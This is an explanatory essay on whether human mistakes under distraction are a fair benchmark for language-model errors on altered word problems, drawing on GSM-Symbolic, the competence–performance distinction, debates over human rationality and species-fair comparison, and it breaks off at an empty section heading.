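# Are human errors under distraction a fair benchmark for the errors of language models on altered inputs?

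## What is being compared, and why it is disputed

Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can solve many problems in arithmetic, logic and programming. But they sometimes fail a problem they can otherwise solve when someone adds an irrelevant sentence or changes the wording, and researchers disagree about what such failures show. Some take them as a sign that the models do not reason. Others reply that people also make mistakes when distracted, and nobody concludes from this that people do not reason. They are using human error as a benchmark for machine error. Whether that benchmark is fair depends a good deal on which human errors one picks and what one wants to learn from the comparison.

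Much of the recent dispute goes back to *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which tested language models on grade-school arithmetic problems with added statements that look relevant but don't affect the answer. This problem set is called GSM-NoOp, and accuracy fell on it for every model tested. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The task is to find his total for the three days. The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both correctly worked out 88 for Sunday, but then subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

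A perturbation is a change to the input that should either leave the correct answer the same or change it in a known way. A distractor, such as the remark about small kiwis, is added information that a solver does not need. Brittleness is a large loss of accuracy after a perturbation that should not matter. Before language models, critics often called the expert systems of classical AI brittle because those systems could not cope with noisy or incomplete knowledge, as *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) points out.

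A language model produces an answer such as 185 one token at a time, a token being a word or piece of a word. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next in the text. Software picks one (the most probable, in the usual set-up of Mirzadeh and colleagues), adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit patterns in a very large body of text. That makes a language model a statistical learner, like the programs that classify images. If the model writes out intermediate steps, those steps become part of the text from which it computes the rest. The mention of the small kiwis therefore stays in the input at every step, and so does the mistaken subtraction once the model has written it.

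### Two arguments

The argument from brittleness runs like this:

1. If a solver gets a problem right by reasoning, a change that leaves the correct answer as it was will not change the solver's answer.
2. Such changes often do change the answers of language models.
3. So language models do not get these problems right by reasoning.

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. They hypothesize that models instead reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. If they are right, a model subtracts the five kiwis because many training problems with a similar sentence called for subtraction. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of the technology, went further in *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning* (2024). He concluded that nobody can build reliable agents on models whose answers change when a few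 irrelevant words change.

Premise 1 is too strong, since no person satisfies it. A workable version would say that a reasoner *rarely* changes its answer, and would specify how rarely. Writers use human performance as the standard, often without any data on it. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models' accuracy varied even when only the names in a problem changed, and remarked that one would not expect this from a grade-school student who understood the mathematics. They tested only models, so the comparison with a student rests on expectation. A 2024 Los Angeles Times column, *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can’t think*, made a similar comparison when it congratulated anyone who answered 190 on doing as well as the average grade-school child.

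Premise 2 is also open to dispute, because deciding that the added clause is irrelevant takes judgment. A reader might reasonably suppose that the questioner mentioned the small kiwis for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a rerun with newer models and newly written distractors, in which the drop nearly vanished once the ambiguous clauses were removed. But *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found some degradation in every model tested, although the stronger ones handled surface changes that preserve the meaning well.

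The reply that people fail too has this form:

1. People sometimes fail problems that they know how to solve, for instance when they are tired or distracted.
2. Nobody infers from those failures that people cannot reason.
3. So a failure of the same sort does not show that a language model cannot reason.

In 2025, LawrenceC, a writer on the forum LessWrong, made a sharp version of this argument in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*. He was responding to a later Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which models failed on long puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs. LawrenceC wrote that he almost certainly could not write out 1,023 moves by hand without a mistake, so by the paper's logic he too lacks generalizable reasoning.

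This reply removes a piece of evidence against reasoning in models but supplies none in favour. It also depends heavily on the phrase "of the same sort". Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (2025), denied that the failures are alike. He argued that people often fail for lack of memory, and that a model with gigabytes of memory should not have that excuse. This claim about causes needs more support, since storage on a computer does not guarantee that a model can keep track of disks while it writes out moves.

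Assumptions about what people do also need checking. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave people the kind of odd instructions that researchers had been giving to models. People reliably ignored irrelevant instructions and did the underlying task anyway, much as models did. Unlike the models, though, they faithfully followed instructions that were deliberately misleading. Someone who had guessed at these results instead of measuring a human baseline (the results of a stated group of people on the items given to a model) could easily have been wrong.

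### Competence and performance

The reply relies on the distinction between performance and competence, which linguists and psychologists have used since the 1960s. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material but fails the exam out of nerves is competent but performs badly, while a student who passes by cheating performs well without being competent. Nerves are an auxiliary factor, which is a cause of failure outside the capacity being tested.

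Auxiliary factors also affect how models perform. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a false-belief test, which measures whether a solver can keep track of what another person wrongly believes. A model that cannot answer in the required format may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible completions. A single failure or success is therefore not enough to establish whether a model has a capacity.

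In these terms, the argument from brittleness is that models perform poorly and therefore lack competence, and the reply is that an auxiliary factor may be to blame. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is always appropriate to discount such errors in people while counting them against models. The kiwi problem is hard to classify because picking out the relevant information is arguably part of what a word problem tests. If it is, the distractor is not an auxiliary factor, and a solver misled by it has failed the test. If the problem tests only arithmetic, the distractor is an auxiliary factor. The distinction between competence and performance does not itself settle which factors are auxiliary, though philosophers have proposed ways to do so.

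### Changes to the solver and changes to the problem

"Distraction" can mean two different things in this debate. In studies of people at work, it usually means something in the surroundings. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* (Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes distraction, which only requires a person to ignore irrelevant information, from interruption, which makes the person suspend a task, do another one and then return. Its example of a distraction is a loud conversation while somebody prepares medication. If a colleague asks the same person to deal with another patient first, that is an interruption, and the person has to remember to come back and where to resume. Interruptions typically make people slower and less accurate. But like fatigue, both the conversation and the colleague's request affect the state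 of the person doing the task and leave the prescription itself unchanged.

The kiwi clause instead alters the problem without disturbing the solver. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used "distractibility" for the effect of irrelevant text on a model's accuracy, so "distraction" and related words now cover both a noisy room and an extra sentence in a problem.

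Popular comparisons often confuse disturbing the person or model with altering the problem. An early case is Sarah Constantin's 2019 blog post *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*. She noticed that text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, looked normal when she skimmed it, and that she saw its absurdities (unicorns with one horn in one sentence and four in the next) only when she read with care. She suggested that people on autopilot do something similar to the model. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander built on this, arguing that most adults make mistakes like those of GPT-3, a later model, unless they focus hard. He also predicted that dreamers would do badly on the same questions. Both posts compare people in an impaired state with a model in its ordinary state, and Marcus's questions to GPT-3 were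 not altered versions of easier ones. People who answer the kiwi result with "people make mistakes in a noisy office" make a similar mismatch, comparing a disturbed person given an unaltered problem with an undisturbed model given an altered one.

Alexander also made a better comparison by putting Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. One child is a tiny sample, and being young is not the same as being distracted, but at least both solvers faced the same questions. The natural human counterpart to GSM-NoOp would be a test in which rested people in a quiet room solve the problem about Oliver's kiwis. An experiment like this, in which people and models get the same items under conditions as equal as possible, is a matched comparison.

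The counterpart of a noisy room is harder to identify for a model. Its internal numbers normally stay fixed after training, so it does not tire from one conversation to the next. Experimenters can limit how much intermediate text it generates before it answers, and Millière and Rathkopf count limits on computation among the auxiliary factors for both people and models. A student who fails a problem in her head, for example, may solve it with pen and paper. Nearly everything else that could disturb a text-only model has to arrive as text. Background chatter would reach it as extra words in the input, so the line between surroundings and problem is less clear for a model than it usually is for a person.

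### Three questions the benchmark might settle

Some people who argue about the kiwi problem want to know whether the model has a capacity, such as mathematical reasoning. The useful benchmark for them is a group of people who clearly have that capacity, working on the same items with comparable instructions. If a fair number of these people also answer 185, then that answer is weak evidence that a solver cannot reason. Errors by interrupted people are much less useful here. They show that competent solvers can fail, which nobody denies, but they don't show how often a distractor misleads a competent solver.

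Others want to know whether models and people work alike. Error rates alone cannot settle this, because two solvers can both score 80% and fail on different items for different reasons. The comparison also has to cover which problems each gets wrong and what triggers the errors. Some triggers seem to be shared. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* notes that the meaning of the words interferes with simple logical reasoning in both people and models. It also tested models on whether an item belongs to a set and found that error patterns often differed wildly between models, so there may be no single model pattern to compare with people's. Good scores do not show that models work like people either. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) concludes that models often surpass people on cognitive tasks yet process language in strikingly different ways.

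A third question, for employers, is whether a model can replace a person in a job. For this purpose, it is fair to compare a distracted person with a model given an altered problem, because the two would face different difficulties at work. Somebody who prepares medication on a hospital ward works amid conversation and interruptions, while a model on the same ward would have to cope with untidy notes full of irrelevant detail. The employer needs to know how many errors each makes on the real work, how serious they are and whether anyone catches them. The software developer Simon Willison takes roughly this practical view. In a remark quoted in Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025), he set aside whether models will lead to human-level AI and said he cares only whether they have useful applications today, once one understands their limits.

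For some jobs, human performance is the wrong benchmark. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (2025), granted that people have trouble with complex problems but argued that this is beside the point, because people build machines to do what they cannot. He noted that calculators do not make arithmetical errors. This seems right as a standard for a tool, but it does not answer LawrenceC, who was asking what a failure reveals about the capacity to reason, since a person who adds less reliably than a calculator can still reason.

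### How to measure the decline

Even when people and models are tested on the same items and the question is settled, the result can depend on how the drop in accuracy is measured. In an invented example, a distractor lowers people's accuracy from 80% to 70% and a model's from 95% to 85%. The odds in the last row of the table are correct answers divided by wrong ones. The odds ratio is the odds after the distractor divided by the odds before it. For people the odds go from 80/20 = 4 to 70/30 ≈ 2.33, and for the model from 95/5 = 19 to 85/15 ≈ 5.67.

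| Measure | People | Model | Who declines more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 10 | 10 | equal |
| Share of original accuracy lost | 12.5% | 10.5% | people |
| Growth in errors | 1.5 times | 3 times | model |
| Odds ratio (lower is worse) | about 0.58 | about 0.30 | model |

So one could accurately report that the distractor hurts both equally, that it hurts people more, or that it hurts the model twice as much. An employer may not care about any of these rows, because with the distractor the model still makes 15 errors in a hundred where people make 30. For measuring how strongly the distractor affects each solver, the growth in errors or the odds ratio is more informative, since a ten-point loss means something different when the solver was nearly perfect. But growth in errors is unstable when there were few errors to begin with. If the model had solved one more problem in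 a hundred both with and without the distractor, its errors would have grown by a factor of 3.5 instead of 3, with the same ten-point loss.

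## Philosophical arguments about a fair comparison

Psychologists and philosophers had much the same argument about people long before language models. In the 1960s and 1970s, experimenters found that educated adults often fail short problems in logic and probability. A famous example is psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people pick E alone, or E and 4.

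### Whether errors show that people are irrational

Some psychologists took such results as evidence that people lack the principles of sound reasoning. One team wrote that people "lack the correct programs for many important judgmental tasks", a criticism that could also be made of chatbots. In *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?*, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1981) quoted and rejected this claim. He argued that errors in these experiments are failures of performance and do not show a flaw in people's underlying competence.

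His main argument starts from where standards of good reasoning come from. People can't check a rule of logic with an instrument, so they ultimately accept it because it fits their considered judgments about which inferences are sound. The same judgments are also the evidence for what human reasoning competence consists of, much as speakers' judgments about sentences are the evidence for the grammar they know. If one set of judgments determines both the standard and the competence, the competence cannot fall short of the standard. An experiment can then reveal only a lapse, a lack of schooling, or the experimenter's own mistake about the right answer.

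That last possibility is a real one. In a problem from this literature, 85% of the cabs in a town are blue and 15% are green. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was green. People typically put the probability that it was green at about 80%. The experimenters' answer, from Bayes' theorem, takes the proportions of cabs into account:

(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 41%

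Cohen defended the popular answer, arguing that the proportions in the whole town need not bear on this accident. I think most statisticians would side with the experimenters, but an answer key can be open to dispute, as the kiwi problem also showed.

He also had a simpler argument, which doesn't depend on where logic comes from. People could not drive cars unless they judged uncertainties fairly well, and the students who fail the experiments go on to run the institutions of modern civilisation. Their failures on a few odd problems therefore have to be weighed against a lot of evidence of competence outside the laboratory.

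*The Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (1981) printed the paper with 29 commentaries, some by psychologists whose work it attacked, including Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and Wason. One weakness of the argument from intuitions is that many people believe, even on reflection, that a coin is due for tails after a run of heads. If considered judgments set the standard, that inference would be sound, and it is not. If only experts' judgments count, ordinary people's competence may fall short of the standard. The argument also implies that no experimental result could count against human rationality, which is a reason to distrust it.

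Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, used data to address the dispute. They considered four explanations for the gap between people's answers and those the experimenter counts as correct: people make passing performance errors, they are limited in how much they can compute, the experimenter applies the wrong standard, or the people tested understand the task differently. They found that the same people tended to err on several problems, which would not happen if errors were only passing slips. On many of the problems, people with higher cognitive ability also erred less. Stanovich and West concluded that limits on computation explain a good deal of the gap. This is less flattering to human reasoners than Cohen's view, because it attributes errors to stable limits rather than to temporary states such as tiredness.

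Dawes (2000) pointed out in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification* that people recognise a sound conclusion more readily than they produce one. He suggested that people often go wrong because they start from an incomplete specification of the problem. If so, someone who fails the card task may still know the relevant logic, and an experimenter can check this by showing her the right answer with its justification.

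### Whether machines are owed the same charity

Cohen's argument from intuitions does not apply to language models. Nobody bases the standards of arithmetic on what models output, so nothing guarantees that a model's competence matches those standards. His argument about cars and institutions does apply to a model, but only to the extent that there is corresponding evidence for that model.

Stanovich and West's approach carries over best to language models. The answer 185 to the problem about Oliver's kiwis could be a passing slip, in which case it should appear in only a few runs when the software picks each word with some randomness, and the model should solve closely related problems. It could reflect a limit on computation, in which case more room for intermediate steps should help. The answer key could be wrong. Or the model could have answered a different question, such as how many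 kiwis of normal size Oliver has, in which case a clearer wording should remove the error. Researchers can test each of these explanations. Charity toward a machine can therefore mean only checking such explanations before concluding that it lacks a capacity, and researchers who skip this check will get some cases wrong. In this sense, machines are owed charity as much as people are.

### Species-fair comparison

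Psychologists who study infants and animals have long tested whether a failure reflects a lack of knowledge or some other limitation. Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, proposed applying their methods to machines. For example, babies may drop their toys because they control their hands poorly, not because they know nothing about gravity. So experimenters used a test that doesn't require infants to use their hands. They showed them a puppet show in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated without support. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, apparently surprised.

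Accommodation can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the syntax, which makes it more plausible that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" when neither success nor failure depends on such superficial constraints. He names three ways to make comparisons fair and illustrates them mostly with image classifiers.

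One way to make the comparison fairer is to limit machines like humans. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a classifier mislabel it, and some researchers saw this as an astonishing difference in how people and machines process information. But a classifier receives the exact digital values, while a person sees the picture through an eye that blurs fine detail. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several classifiers and looked for changes that still fooled them. To make the classifiers label a cat as a dog, they had to add features that looked doglike to people as well, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog.

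Another way to make the comparison fair is to limit humans in the same way as machines. Image classifiers confidently label some meaningless patterns as, for example, a crossword puzzle. They cannot answer "stripes on a swirling background" because they must choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone showed people the same patterns and similarly restricted their answers. People then agreed with the classifiers more often than expected by chance.

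The remaining approach is to align the task with each species, even if that means using different materials. People can recognise an object in a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy drops sharply. Classifiers' accuracy seemed to decline gradually on the same patches, which experimenters had selected by testing people. When Funke and colleagues used patches selected by testing classifiers, the classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply too.

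Firestone did not intend these cases to excuse machine errors in general. His example of a failure that remains under fair testing is judging whether two simple shapes are the same or different. Kim and colleagues trained nine image classifiers on such problems, and all did about as well as guessing. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best classifier was still not clearly above chance after a million examples. Blurred vision and an awkward list of labels could not explain the gap, because people did better with their ordinary eyesight, and people and classifiers had the same two answers to choose from. Firestone concluded that the difference between people and these particular designs was probably deep.

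One difficulty in applying Firestone's proposal to altered word problems is that aligning the tasks can remove the difference in dispute. In the patch experiments, people and classifiers relied on different parts of the picture. Firestone treats this as fairly minor compared with the shared pattern of collapse, but it is the main result if the question is whether model errors have different triggers from human ones. Suppose researchers collected irrelevant sentences that mislead people and a separate set that misleads models, and found an equally steep drop in accuracy for both. They would have shown that both are brittle and that different things trigger their errors.

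The other difficulty concerns retraining. Many image classifiers relied on texture, so they labelled a cat with elephant skin an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures in which texture didn't help identify the object, and these classifiers relied on shape, as people do. Firestone took this to show that the classifiers could use shape all along but had no need to. It seems to me more accurate to say that classifiers of that design could *learn* to use shape. Similarly, if a language model copes with irrelevant sentences after extra training on them, this shows that its design can learn to do so, but leaves open whether the model could do so before the training.

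### An inflated picture of people

Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that critics of neural networks often compare them with an imaginary human. He calls this bias "anthropofabulation". It combines a definition of a mental capacity in purely human terms with an exaggerated view of how well people exercise it. The exaggeration comes from introspection and cultural ideas about human reason, and few people check it against data.

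Comparative psychologists made unfair comparisons between humans and other animals before researchers made them between humans and language models. In some studies, human children sat on the lap of someone they knew, while chimpanzees dealt with strangers through Plexiglas. Experimenters who assumed that human ability needs no such support had no reason to notice the difference.

Buckner examined four complaints about neural networks: that they need too much data, that small changes fool them, that nobody can see why they decide as they do, and that they chase rewards instead of solving the problem. For each complaint, he looked at what people do. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and the brain replays experiences during sleep, so tens of thousands of examples may be a fairer count than the single example critics may assume. People also chase rewards,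 as when players of the video game *Fallout 4* spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned a little experience. People blame the game's design for this and don't infer that the players misunderstood what games are for.

Buckner's discussion of small changes bears most directly on brittleness. In the standard example, a classifier labels a picture a panda with 57.7% confidence, then labels it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after an invisible change. Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on such altered pictures did well on ordinary new ones, and that accuracy on ordinary pictures fell when they removed the features that made classifiers vulnerable. So the features are useful clues that people don't perceive. Buckner inferred that the gibbon label, which most observers call a blunder, may not be a simple mistake, though he granted that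 attackers can still exploit it.

That defence does not extend to the kiwi problem. Someone could argue that the label "gibbon" picks up a real regularity in the pixels, but 185 is wrong on the intended reading of the problem. Buckner set language aside in his article, so he was not defending such answers. His demand for data about people does apply, though, and Mirzadeh and colleagues had none for their comparison with a grade-school student.

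He also warned against words such as "genuine" and "real". For example, some critics call learning "real" only if the learner can formally demonstrate what it has learned, and by that definition children do not really learn to walk. If a critic grants that language models solve problems but denies that this is *genuine* reasoning, it is worth asking which test result would change the critic's mind.

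People can underrate human performance as easily as they can overrate it, but Buckner gives underrating little attention. Someone keen to excuse a model can portray people as careless, half-asleep and easily fooled. Testing people is the remedy for both errors.

### Auxiliary factors in language models

Millière and Rathkopf extended this line of thought to language models, and they give the most detailed account available of when a model's failure should be discounted. Psychologists who study people are as wary of inferring incompetence from failure as they are of inferring competence from success. Researchers who study language models, they claim, are wary almost exclusively of inferring competence from success. This caution is reasonable, since many people are too ready to see human qualities in a chatbot, but it doesn't justify a bias in the opposite direction.

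They call the resulting mistake "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a model that fails a test of some competence *always* lacks that competence. They accept that failure is evidence of this, but not that it is conclusive. They find three reasons a language model might fail such a test despite having the competence.

A test may require something besides the capacity it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank tested whether language models are sensitive to grammar in two ways. They asked a model which of two sentences is better, such as "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and had it answer 1 or 2. They also compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences, which often gave better results. Millière and Rathkopf call an extra requirement an auxiliary demand if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capacity under test. Having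 to answer 1 or 2 meets both conditions, because explicitly judging a sentence is different from following grammar. They also discuss disputes over nested grammar, where people had received more orientation than the models, and over letter puzzles that required counting.

**Limits on computation at test time.** A model that must answer at once can do only a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces. Writing out intermediate steps first gives it more, and without them it cannot solve some problems that need many steps in sequence. Geiping and colleagues separated the effect of extra computation from the ability to put reasoning into words by building a model that refines its internal state repeatedly before producing any text. In one test sentence, somebody made mini lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the [blank] "were too big". The same trained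 model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of refinement and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more rounds.

**Interference between mechanisms.** A model may contain a sound method for a problem and also a cruder one that interferes with it. Studies of small networks that learn modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2) suggest that a network can have a general method while memorised answers from training still cause errors on new sums.

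The kiwi error could be an instance of interference, in which the model has a sound method for adding up fruit but a habit of using every number in the text disrupts it. Millière and Rathkopf's test for such cases is whether the cause of the failure belongs to the parts and operations that explain the model's successes. A model might solve ordinary word problems by turning every number and cue word into an operation, which works on school problems because nearly every number in them matters. In that case, the process that yields 185 also yields the correct answers elsewhere, and the failure shows what the model's competence consists of. If a separate process solves the ordinary problems, the failure is auxiliary. Accuracy scores alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, so Millière and Rathkopf recommend examining the models' internal workings.

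A further bias, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a model's success because the model works differently from people, even when it performs as well as they do or better. Suppose a model learns a general method of addition that no person uses. They argue that it can add, because the method handles new sums. A model that looked up answers in an enormous table could not add in this sense, since it would fail on any sum outside the table. They judge a method by how general and flexible it is, not by whether it resembles a human one.

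If a model need not resemble people to be competent, then making the same errors as people does little to show that it is competent. This is a problem for those who defend models by saying that people fail too. The same error may come from quite different processes in people and in models.

An objector may insist that people are the only possible yardstick for language models, because human beings are the only undisputed case of thinking with language and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers have to begin with human capacities as a guide to what to look for, but should not treat them as necessary conditions. If researchers find that models have an ability that cuts across the human categories, they should revise the categories.

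### How to tell an explanation from an excuse

An appeal to auxiliary factors can rescue any hypothesis. Whenever a model fails a test, its defender can blame some interfering factor, and then blame a different one if the model fails the next test. Such an appeal is useful only if it predicts which change will restore success. The better examples above all make such a prediction. Hu and Frank changed how they read off the answer, and Geiping and colleagues allowed more rounds of computation. Nim's teachers replaced speech with signs, and when this did not help enough, the excuse about his vocal tract became much weaker.

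The change must also not remove the difficulty being tested. If a model answers 190 after somebody deletes the remark about small kiwis, that shows only that it can add. A general warning that some information may be irrelevant is a harder case, because it prompts the solver to look for such information but leaves the solver to identify it. The warning is fair in a test of whether solvers can identify irrelevant information when asked, but it should be withheld from both models and people in a test of whether they notice such information unprompted.

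As a control, researchers can give the same assistance to a solver that clearly lacks the capacity being tested, such as a much weaker model or a child who has not yet learned multiplication. If that solver improves just as much, the assistance probably supplied the answer.

Even when an explanation passes these tests, the rest of the evidence differs between people and models. A psychologist who excuses a student's failure knows a great deal about people in general and usually something about this student. Millière and Rathkopf similarly note that the methods of psychology rest on many background assumptions about how people operate, which may not hold for language models. A model's high score on familiar problems is weaker evidence of competence than a student's, since the training text may have included very similar problems. Success on problems that could not have been in the training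 text would be much stronger evidence. The amount of such evidence varies between models and changes quickly, so it makes little sense to grant or refuse the benefit of the doubt to language models as a class.

### "People fail too"

A *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too") answers a criticism by pointing out that the critic has the same fault. It is usually worthless as a defence. A surgeon who leaves a sponge in a patient is not excused because other surgeons have done it, and a model that miscounts kiwis has made an error whether or not people make the same one.

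Pointing out that people make similar errors is a proper argument when the critic has relied on a general principle that a single misled reasoner would refute, such as the first premise of the argument from brittleness. Buckner's points about people have this form. He was answering the claim that neural networks are *fundamentally unlike* human minds, and evidence that people share a fault is relevant to that claim. If the complaint had been that neural networks are unreliable, the same evidence would have been a mere tu quoque.

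A failure on an altered problem is weaker evidence that a solver lacks a certain capacity if solvers with that capacity often fail too. Suppose, in an invented case, that the odds are initially even that a solver has the capacity, and that solvers without it fail the problem 90% of the time. If solvers with the capacity fail 2% of the time, one failure lowers the probability that this solver has it to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2%. If they fail 30% of the time, the probability falls only to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.90), or 25%. A human baseline is a way of estimating how often solvers with the capacity fail, so the fact that people fail too can weaken the argument from brittleness a good deal, provided that somebody has measured how often they do.

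But the possibility of an occasional lapse weakens the evidence from a single failure much more than the evidence from a series. If the solver fails three such problems and the failures are independent, the 25% figure drops to 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.729), or under 4%. Occasional human lapses therefore cannot excuse a model that fails most problems of a given type.

The calculation also assumes that competent models fail at the same rate as competent people. A competent model might fail more often if auxiliary factors affect models but not people, or it might fail less often because it doesn't get bored. Relying on a human baseline here therefore assumes some similarity between the two, which has to be supported by independent evidence about the causes of their errors.

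A blunter view is that human performance is irrelevant because the benchmark is the correct answer, 190. That benchmark is enough for measuring accuracy, comparing two models, or deciding whether a program meets a fixed requirement. But it doesn't show how much a wrong answer reveals about the solver's underlying ability, because no real solver is always correct. Sometimes people also have to settle what the correct answer is. If most careful readers of a problem take the extra clause as a request to leave out the small kiwis, the answer key is flawed. Human answers can expose this, though a majority can be wrong, as in Wason's card task.

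### Which people should count

The result of a comparison with people can depend on whether those people are six-year-olds or professors of mathematics. Firestone gives an example from Brain-Score, which rates programs by how closely they match the behaviour and brain activity of adult humans and other primates. A small child would almost certainly get a low behavioural score and so count as not very brain-like, despite having a human brain.

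Children are a natural choice for grade-school arithmetic, but a poor one for showing that competent solvers fail, because a child who answers 185 may not yet be competent. Data from children are better suited to other questions, such as whether a model's errors resemble those of a learner at some stage.

Adults who clearly can solve the problems are a better comparison group, and for grade-school problems that includes most adults. The simplest way to identify them is to choose people who solve the unaltered problems. But a few of those people will have answered correctly by luck, and they will do worse the next time even if nobody alters the problems. So the experimenter should select both people and models on one set of problems, then compare their results on altered and unaltered versions of another set.

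Experts' scores estimate how well a person can do under good conditions, which is closest to what "competence" means. These scores are valuable when the material is specialised, but on a word problem like the one about Oliver's kiwis, expertise adds little, except perhaps more suspicion of the question. Comparisons of the work that people and models do should include tired professionals.

Many researchers use crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, because they are cheap and plentiful, but some are inattentive. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend using test questions to detect and exclude inattentive workers. This makes sense when the aim is to learn what attentive people can do. But if the claim is that ordinary people often fail from inattention, the screening removes those failures and makes people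 look more reliable than they are. Experimenters should therefore report results with and without the excluded workers. Screening with a trick question that contains irrelevant information would be even worse, because it would select people for the skill being tested.

Published human baselines often leave out facts needed to judge them. Cowley and colleagues looked at the basis for a claim that models had overtaken people on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks. For some of the tasks, they could not find how many people took the test, how the researchers had recruited them or how much their scores varied. An often-cited paper on image classification claimed better-than-human accuracy based on a comparison with a single human annotator.

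Their own experiment illustrates why it is useful to measure both solvers under more than one condition. They showed people computer-generated objects that nobody could have seen before, with five examples of each familiar class and only one of a new class, and then asked them to classify further objects. Blurred reminder pictures stayed available to avoid testing memory, and the classes had letters instead of meaningful names. After quality checks, they analysed data from 134 participants. The machine was an image classifier that compared each object with stored examples.

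| Type of trial | People | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, familiar class | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Easy, new class | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| Hard, familiar class | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| Hard, new class | 70.4% | 36.7% |

The classifier was more accurate than people on hard objects from familiar classes, and a test that stopped there could have supported a claim of superhuman performance. But its accuracy roughly halved when it had only one example of a new class, while people did about as well as before. Cowley and colleagues attribute the drop to how the classifier handled the unequal numbers of examples, so the result does not show that machines in general have this weakness. It is still a clear case of a solver that does well on average but has a weakness people do not share.

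*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reports on the chemical and biological capabilities of AI models. Under this standard, developers should report how many people were in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a baseline should explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of reference. This rule seems sensible for research on brittleness too. It would let researchers leave out a human comparison, but not compare models with an untested assumption about how people would perform.

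### Conditions for a fair test

The philosophers and psychologists above would want different things from an experiment with altered word problems. Cohen would want the experimenters to check the answer key first, then weigh any failures against what the solver manages elsewhere. Stanovich and West would need many problems per solver, because only a pattern of errors can distinguish a slip from a stable limit. Buckner would consider it essential to test people too, and to examine their successes and failures as sceptically as the machine's.

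Firestone asks that humans and models be tested under equal or suitably adapted constraints, and would count only a failure that persists under those constraints as a sign of a deep difference. Millière and Rathkopf also ask for comparable task demands, but in addition to behavioural evidence they would want evidence about which internal process produced the errors. Someone who cares only about correct answers needs a clear answer key and a representative set of problems, but no comparison with humans.

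Most of these demands are compatible, but equal conditions and adapted conditions can conflict. If people get a practice round because they need one to understand the task, equal conditions would require giving the model worked examples. Adapted conditions would require them only if the model needs them, and it might need something else, such as room for intermediate steps. Experimenters can avoid choosing in advance by testing both people and the model with and without the help, on altered and unaltered problems. If the help closes the gap on altered problems, the original comparison was probably measuring unequal preparation. If a gap remains, the defender of the model has to name another factor and say what would remove it.

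## Human errors under interruption, noise and irrelevant information

Psychologists measured how disturbances affect people long before anyone compared people with language models. Their experiments give some idea of how often competent people fail, which anyone who replies that "people fail too" needs to know. The failure rate varies a great deal. An interruption of a few seconds makes people lose their place in a task a few more times in a hundred, while a question containing one wrong name can fool most adults who know the right one.

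### Interruption

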